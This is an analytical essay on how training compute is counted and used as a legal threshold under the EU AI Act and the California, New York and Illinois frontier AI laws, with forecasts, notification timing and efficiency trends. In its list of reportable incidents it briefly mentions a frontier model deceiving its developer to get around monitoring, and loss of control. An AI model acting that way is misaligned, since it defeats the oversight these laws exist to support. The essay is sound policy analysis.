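The Commission's rules are somewhat inconsistent about extra compute that a developer uses to have more to choose from. If a developer generates 100 samples and rejects 90, the compute for all 100 counts, but if it trains ten versions of a model and rejects nine, only the compute for the version it keeps counts.

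Excluding failed runs makes sense for a threshold meant to predict what one model can do. Failed runs may teach the researchers a lot, but they add little to the final model. But a regulator that wants to know how much effort a company puts into frontier development would need to count them, since they occupy chips just as successful runs do.

### Merged models and open starting points

Developers sometimes combine models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from the weights of an old one. The European Commission includes the compute that went into all the weights used. The Frontier Model Forum also adds up the compute of separately trained models if the developer combines them and then trains the result further. It doesn't add up the compute of a chatbot and a separate safety filter that merely work together.

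Erben and colleagues count computation differently depending on how models are combined. Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds almost nothing to the total, because each checkpoint's computation already includes that of the earlier ones. If a developer trains several specialists from the same base model and merges them, the base model's training counts once and each specialist's extra training is added. But if existing models become the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, only the largest of them counts.

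If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, its starting total would be 10^25 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' rule and 10^26 under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues argue that combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, and that counting the compute of every model could discourage useful techniques. They admit that developers could use their rule to hide compute, but saw no evidence of developers doing so.

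When a developer builds on an open model, Casper and colleagues would leave the computation used to train that model out of the total, because records of how open models were made are often unreliable and anyone can easily start from the same model. They would still count it if the developer itself released the model recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, complete it in private and count only the computation used to finish it.

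The Commission counts the compute behind the starting weights, but it uses a separate test to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's commentary, explains that the company takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

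### Work done only for safety

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of a model's total the computation spent on work that reduces risks to society without making the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. A developer near a threshold shouldn't have a reason to do less of this work. To discourage companies from labelling ordinary development as safety work, they would require a justification that an auditor could check.

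Erben and colleagues reject the exemption for safety training. They argue that safety training often also makes a model more capable, and that the two purposes are hard to separate. Exempting techniques by their intended outcome would also make the total a less consistent measure.

The European Commission already excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they diagnose the model without improving it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about safety training that changes the weights, which has often used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, for safety and everything else, took about 1% of its pretraining compute. Exempting such a small share would rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold, so it's probably not worth the arguments over what qualifies.

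### One project, four totals

A hypothetical project shows how much the counting rules matter. A company takes another developer's two-year-old open model and trains it much further. It merges in a specialist branch, then continues with reinforcement learning and some training purely for safety. The company trains partly on private text written by its own unreleased teacher model and buys more text from a competitor. It also abandons several versions along the way.

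All figures in the table are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so a total of 10 equals 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order.

| Work | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model used as starting point | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Main training run | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
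| Specialist branch, merged in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safety-only training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Generating private synthetic text | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Purchased outputs | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Training the teacher | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Abandoned versions | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **16.8** | **8.0** | **10.3** | **8.0** | **15.1** |

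The same project is below 10^26 FLOP under two rule sets, just above it under the Commission's, and about 50% above it under Casper and colleagues' principles. The difference between the lowest and highest totals comes mainly from the computation used for the teacher model, the abandoned versions and the synthetic text.

The Forum's column involves some interpretation, because its brief has no rule on synthetic data or on a single open starting model. Counting the generated and purchased text would raise the column's total to 10.3. Under Erben and colleagues' significance test, the company could also leave out the reinforcement learning, the specialist branch and the safety training, which together make up just under 19% of the Erben total, and would then report 6.5.

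The Commission's figure is also imprecise, because developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A company whose true total was 10.3 could report 8, provided this was its honest best estimate. The margin exists partly because companies have to make estimates before training is complete. The Forum is much stricter about shortcuts in the calculation, and accepts only those that together change the total by less than 5%.

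### Itemised reports

A single total hides the choices behind it. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised accounting report that an auditor could check. For each activity, the developer would state:

- what the activity was and why the developer did it;
- whether it relied on open resources or was purely for safety, with evidence where necessary;
- how the developer made any estimates;
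- the calculation, and the resulting cost and compute.

Casper and colleagues compare detailed reports to the records that companies send to financial regulators. They acknowledge that the reports would be a burden, and that sharing sensitive information with a regulator creates a security risk. The European Commission asks only that developers document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

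The main advantage of an itemised report over a single total of 8.0 is that a regulator can use it to calculate the total under any of the four rule sets, as in the table. The regulator could also see when a company had moved work from a category that counts into one that doesn't. Changing the definition later would not require new measurements, although it might bring old models above a threshold.

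### Counting a model's whole ancestry

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would count more computation than any of the four rule sets. It proposes basing limits on AI on the total computation in a model's "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation that could have changed the model if its result had been different. The graph includes training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If some of the data came from another model, the graph also includes that model's training, the training of any models that produced its data, and so on.

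The recursion stops where a person has significantly changed the input. For a model trained only on human writing, the total is the usual training compute. A distilled model's total also includes its teacher's training compute. Aguirre excludes trial models that people rejected using their own judgement.

In the invented project, this would remove the abandoned versions and restore everything else, for a subtotal of 14.3 units. The company also bought text from a competitor, which took 0.3 units to generate. If training the competitor's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, counting it would add 20 units and bring the total to 34.3, or 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That total still excludes any models used to produce the competitor's own data.

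Counting the computation used to train any model whose output became training data would close the distillation loophole, but this rule would be very hard to apply. A company that trained on a competitor's output would need the competitor's training figures, which are usually secret, and records of where every dataset came from. Web pages now contain a lot of unlabelled machine-written text, so most new models have probably been trained on the output of many unknown models. A regulator could ignore text published before a fixed date, but that wouldn't help with newer text.

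The stopping rule is also vague. An editor who corrects a few words in a model's answer has changed the input, but perhaps not significantly. The exemption for abandoned trials depends on whether a person or software rejected them. If ten models were trained, the nine rejected ones would seem to count if software chose the best, but not if a researcher did.

The larger problem is that the graph records whether a computation could have influenced a model, but not how much. A university that fine-tuned a small model on a thousand answers from a 10^26 FLOP model would have to count all 10^26 FLOP towards its own model's total. That total would put the university alongside the largest developers, so a compute threshold would no longer separate those developers from everyone else.

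## What do the laws require of developers above a compute threshold?

As of December 2026, at least four laws in force or about to take effect impose duties on developers based on training compute: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Threshold** | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
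| **What counts** | Floating-point operations in activities that improve the model before deployment | Integer or floating-point operations in the original run and later modifications | As California | As California |
| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California |
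| **Reports** | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; serious incidents | Safety framework, a report on each model, internal-use risk summaries, critical incidents | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As New York, plus an independent audit |
| **To whom** | European Commission | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the emergency management agency; the Attorney General |
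| **When** | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | Model report by release; incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | Model report by release; incidents within 72 hours; statement and audit every year |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
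| **Status** | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the three American ones.

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also classify a model this way based on its own assessment, regardless of training compute. Erben and colleagues see this as a reason not to expect the threshold to be perfect.

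The developer's notification must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice requires a compute estimate. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to train the model.

Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold must also document the compute they used, the training time and the energy consumption, and hand this over on request, unless they release the model as open source.

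A developer can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If training went badly, for instance, the developer might show that the model scores well below the leading ones. Erben and colleagues point out that this is difficult before training, when there is no model to test, and suggest comparing the planned design with existing models instead. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

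A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company could therefore add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming the provider of the result, although that is three times the amount that triggers notification for a new model.

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

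### Compute and revenue in three American states

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define it in almost the same words. Because the definition includes integer operations, a developer can't avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic, as it might try to do in Europe.

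New York adopted this definition only when it amended the RAISE Act. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amendment replaced the original article with text close to California's.

The states combine the compute test with a revenue test:

| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
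| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up to 10^26 operations** | No duties | No duties |
| **More than 10^26 operations** | Short model report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and exposure to fines |

The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a small subsidiary. A developer above both thresholds must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to deploy a model and secures unreleased weights. It must also summarise its risk assessments in each model report. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

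The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to these large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face these penalties. In California, its employees could still sue if it retaliated against them for whistleblowing, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

This gap could matter because a start-up could use investors' money to pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP long before it earned $500 million a year. Such a run would cost about $70 million on Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate.

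Earlier bills used the model's compute cost instead of the developer's revenue. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The original RAISE Act used the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and that number would have risen as compute became cheaper. A revenue test avoids this drift, but it treats identical models differently depending on their developers' revenue.

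SB 1047 also treated a covered model as a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The enacted laws have no separate threshold for fine-tuning and add the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so on a natural reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is not a frontier developer. The Illinois definition is worded slightly differently and is a little less clear on this point.

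None of the three statutes mentions synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. A developer whose compute total is 8 × 10^25 operations under one set of counting rules and 1.03 × 10^26 under another can't tell from the text alone whether the law applies.

### What the states receive

A model report under California's SB 53 must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to give the training compute, so the law relies on a number that the developer calculates and need not send to anyone. The EU, by contrast, requires evidence of the compute in the notification.

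New York and Illinois could ask for the figure without new legislation. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contacts, and both laws let the agency require other information. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

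The incident reports are narrower than they sound. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
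- unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, the weights that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A thief could thus copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt.

Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

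Illinois also requires an annual audit of compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor might look at compute records to establish which models are covered, but the Act doesn't require it to recalculate the totals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the disclosure and whistleblower duties from January 2027 and the framework and audit duties from January 2028.

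The same law firm describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since developers release frontier models nationwide. OpenAI supports this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's legislature found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so they have reason to be comfortable with a law that mainly makes an existing practice mandatory.

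California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### The federal reports that stopped

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Executive Order 14110 (DLA Piper, 2025). The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training runs above that threshold, who owned and protected the resulting weights, and how the models had done in red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The state laws have no such lower threshold and apply only to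 general-purpose models, so they don't cover specialised biology models, however much compute is used.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast networking between the machines, to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their BF16 peak. The order's two thresholds fitted together reasonably well, since the smallest reportable cluster could perform the 10^26 operations of the smallest reportable training run in 11.6 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

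Erben and colleagues write that the scheme would also have American cloud companies identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the developers' reports quarterly. A company would have had to report if it was carrying out a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do either within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The states later adopted the order's threshold for models but not its reporting requirements for planned runs or clusters.

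### When should a regulator hear about a training run?

The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when a model meets the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. These dates can be weeks apart. On 16,384 H100s at 41% utilisation, Llama 3.1 405B would have reached 10^25 FLOP after about 17 days of training. If the developer could wait until the model reached the threshold and then take the full two weeks, it would notify the Commission on about day 31. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, the model would reach the threshold in under three days.

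In most cases, though, the developer knows much earlier, because nobody reserves thousands of chips without a plan. Erben and colleagues set out what a developer is likely to know at each stage:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Rough number of parameters and amount of data |
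| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and estimates based on smaller runs |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual speed |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final total |

They recommend notification at the resource-commitment stage, when the compute estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. Earlier notice would give the regulator longer to prepare, but would cause false alarms when plans change. Notice after the compute has been used would contain exact figures but come too late to prevent anything.

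The study is inconsistent about the date. Its table puts the commitment of resources between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary recommends notice three to four weeks before training, but also says that developers would know one to three weeks before. These differences matter to a regulator that needs, say, four weeks to set up an evaluation, but they matter less if the evaluation can only begin months later, when the model exists.

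Erben and colleagues would therefore spread the reporting over the project. The first notice would cover the plan: the number and type of chips, expected utilisation, number format, estimated hardware failures, shortest and longest likely duration, and the method behind the compute estimate. A second submission would follow at the end of training and a third once the model was final. The regulator would learn little about the model's risks from the early notice, but could compare the plan with the final figures.

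The scheme assumes that training has a clear beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, updating one model so that its compute builds up gradually. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification could depend on a commitment to a training programme that the developer expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If one company extends another's model, notice would be due when the combined compute is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. A developer adding a little compute each month could still argue for a long time that crossing the threshold wasn't certain.

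The state laws don't require advance notice of a training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and the framework duties can apply from then on. The report on a model is due only when the company deploys it, so a model kept for the developer's own use doesn't need one. The state learns of that model's risks only through the internal-use summaries, which smaller frontier developers don't have to send.

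### How many models will pass each threshold?

Because training runs keep getting larger, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many. They start by estimating that the world's total compute for AI work will grow 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast based on chip supply and spending, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute. They give 3.4 three times the weight of 6.3, a choice they admit is subjective.

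Kumar and Manning then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of that year's training compute.

The result depends heavily on the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest model. There is room for at most two models of that size if the share is half, and for twenty if it is 5%. Kumar and Manning varied this share between those values and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

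The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
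| Over 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

At the time of the forecast, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. They had built the statistical model with data from the same years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. They left 2024 out of the fitting but supplied the size of that year's largest AI model. The method then gave 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP for 2024, compared with 24 in Epoch AI's count.

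The forecast covers a different set of models from those the laws regulate. It includes models released only in China, and image and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose AI. It leaves out modified versions that could bring new companies under the rules, and it relies on a database of notable models, which misses some ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning therefore think their medians are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the total number of models above a threshold.

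Projections of how many models exceed a compute threshold can be very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The upper end is too high to be of much use in planning a regulator's staffing.

### Should the European threshold rise to 10^26?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the 10^25 threshold covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Each assessment requires expert staff, so assessing more models would mean less scrutiny of the most advanced ones. A low threshold could also discourage smaller developers and research institutions from entering the European market.

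The forecasts support the argument about numbers, but only for a while. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, 24 models would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026, compared with 77 above 10^25. By the end of 2027 the higher threshold would cover 47 models, about as many as the lower one covered at the end of 2025, so raising the threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the Commission's caseload by roughly two years.

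It would also release about fifty models from the presumption, some of which may be very capable. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be more capable than one trained with 10^26 two years earlier. The threshold should fall over time if its purpose is to cover every model above a certain level of capability, but rise if its purpose is to show the regulator what is new at the frontier.

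Erben and colleagues list this as an open question, but their recommendation clearly favours the second purpose. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models, and would deal with capable models trained with little compute by other means. For example, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it must first identify the model. Society may also adapt to a capability that was once alarming, which is another argument for letting the threshold rise.

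I would put more weight on the capacity argument than on the claim that older models are harmless.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

A regulator could avoid repeated decisions about the threshold by tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 a year. Actual numbers would be less steady, and the observed counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

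A moving threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer starting a training run may not know where the threshold will be when the run ends. Kumar and Manning describe a version that partly solves this, in which the regulator fixes the reference model for three months at a time. Erben and colleagues warn that a leading company could influence the threshold through what it discloses. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, a company that announces a run of 10^27 FLOP raises it to 10^26 and exempts every model below that, including its own smaller ones. A moving threshold could also exempt a dangerous model because a competitor has trained a larger one, even though the model is no safer than before.

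The alternative is to review the threshold regularly. The training compute of the largest models is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for roughly a doubling. In the summary of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year, covering how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. In the main text, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, partly because developers might time their projects around fixed review dates. The two approaches are compatible. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing projected thresholds in advance so that developers can plan.

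The Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold through secondary legislation. The states have made their threshold harder to change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can amend them. The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois will include any recommended changes in annual reports that begin in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively.

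A fixed threshold causes the states fewer problems than it would cause the Commission. The states' most demanding duties, the framework and the Illinois audit, apply to each large developer rather than each model, so a company that releases five frontier models still needs only one framework and one audit a year. In the EU, every additional model above the threshold needs its own notification and evaluation.

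California's department also has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 does fairly well on the first two, because developers can estimate compute in advance and the test depends on a single number. It does badly on the third, because developers don't have to disclose how much compute they used.

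## Is one model's training compute still the right thing to measure?

The EU AI Act and the three American state laws start from the training compute of a single model. That made sense while each new generation of leading models took far more compute to train than the last. OpenAI used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered version of GPT, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

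### How GPT-5 did more with less

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Researchers then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it took far less additional compute because post-training had used so little.

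In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer using the old methods might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it would get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. This is a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies between tests.

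A saving of that size can move a model across a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the whole range is above the American threshold of 10^26.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-5's training passed 10^26 FLOP. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, GPT-5 would have passed 10^26 only if its later training took at least as much compute as the base model. Had the state laws been in force, they might have covered the older model but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is better.

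Some of the reasons for this reversal were temporary. OpenAI was short of time, and post-training a larger model would have needed more experiments and more data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would take a large amount of compute.

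Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. He didn't expect such a run until 2027.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, according to the organisation's *Data Insights*, but that can't confirm the prediction, because better training methods also raise scores.

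Even if very large runs return, the link between compute and capability has been loose for some time. By Epoch AI's count, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would multiply it by 56 over the same period. So the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Transformer notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

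### Better answers from a finished model

A developer can also improve a model's answers without training it further. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best.

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much, but the model's training total stays the same. A billion of the longer answers would use 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold, but none of it would count under any training-compute rule.

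The capabilities of such a model therefore depend on how much its user spends. An evaluator with a small budget may see the model fail at a dangerous task, and someone with a larger budget may later get it to succeed.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this weakens nearly every major frontier AI law, because the laws assume that capability comes from scaling up pretraining. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute used for training, and he thinks a regulator would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover reasoning models. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining stops being the bottleneck, so a regulator could no longer count on knowing which few companies matter. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Epoch AI and Transformer later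 interpreted that period as a pause.

Reinforcement learning and inference cause different problems for these laws. Reinforcement learning is training, so both the European and the American definitions include it, and a developer that counts carefully would see its total rise as it used more reinforcement learning. Neither definition counts inference for users.

One limit on inference is that someone has to pay for it every time. Epoch AI points out that a developer can't spread this cost over more users, as it can with training. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. A task that only a rich user can afford this year may be cheap the next, so a threshold for inference compute would also go out of date.

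### The objection and the filter defence

AI researcher Sara Hooker made an early and much-cited case against compute thresholds in 2024. Heim and Koessler say she questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. They replied that some of her challenges were relevant, but that she had misdescribed the laws and misjudged the purpose of a threshold, which is only to be a first filter.

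Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that if regulators dropped the threshold and went straight to measuring dangerous capabilities, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford. It adds that other filters often come too late. The number of users, for example, isn't known until after release.

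The argument that the compute threshold is only a filter is a much better defence of false alarms than of misses. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but the evaluation corrects the mistake, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated, so the mistake isn't corrected.

Part of Heim and Koessler's argument is also out of date. They advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training used little by comparison. It was usually around 1% of pretraining compute and, leaving aside one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew. They recommended this even though they accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI's range for the reasoning training of OpenAI's o-series already went up to 30% of the base model's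 compute. The laws avoid this problem because they count post-training.

Heim and Koessler also considered thresholds hard to evade, because a developer that used less compute would generally get a weaker model. They expected efficiency to improve, but gradually. But if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance tenfold within about a year.

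A weaker form of the defence still holds. Transformer suggests adding reinforcement learning or inference compute to the test, or covering any model with high compute, high cost, or capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". The capability condition is the most useful for catching efficient models, but it requires testing them first, which the filter was supposed to avoid.

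### Most research compute goes elsewhere

One model's training total is also a poor measure of how much compute its developer is using. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. It started with press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Adding training brought R&D compute to $5 billion, and adding inference brought the total to $6.8 billion.

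Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run behind each model that OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, allowing for a delay between training and release. GPT-4.5's run was by far the most expensive, at about $390 million if we take the midpoint of each of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of R&D compute spending and 7% of total compute spending. The other $4.5 billion of R&D compute spending went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research.

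The uncertainties are large because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research. The two-year assumption matters less. The final runs would come to about 7% of R&D compute if OpenAI was spreading research costs over four years, and about 12% if the $1 billion was the whole year's cost. The figures presumably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

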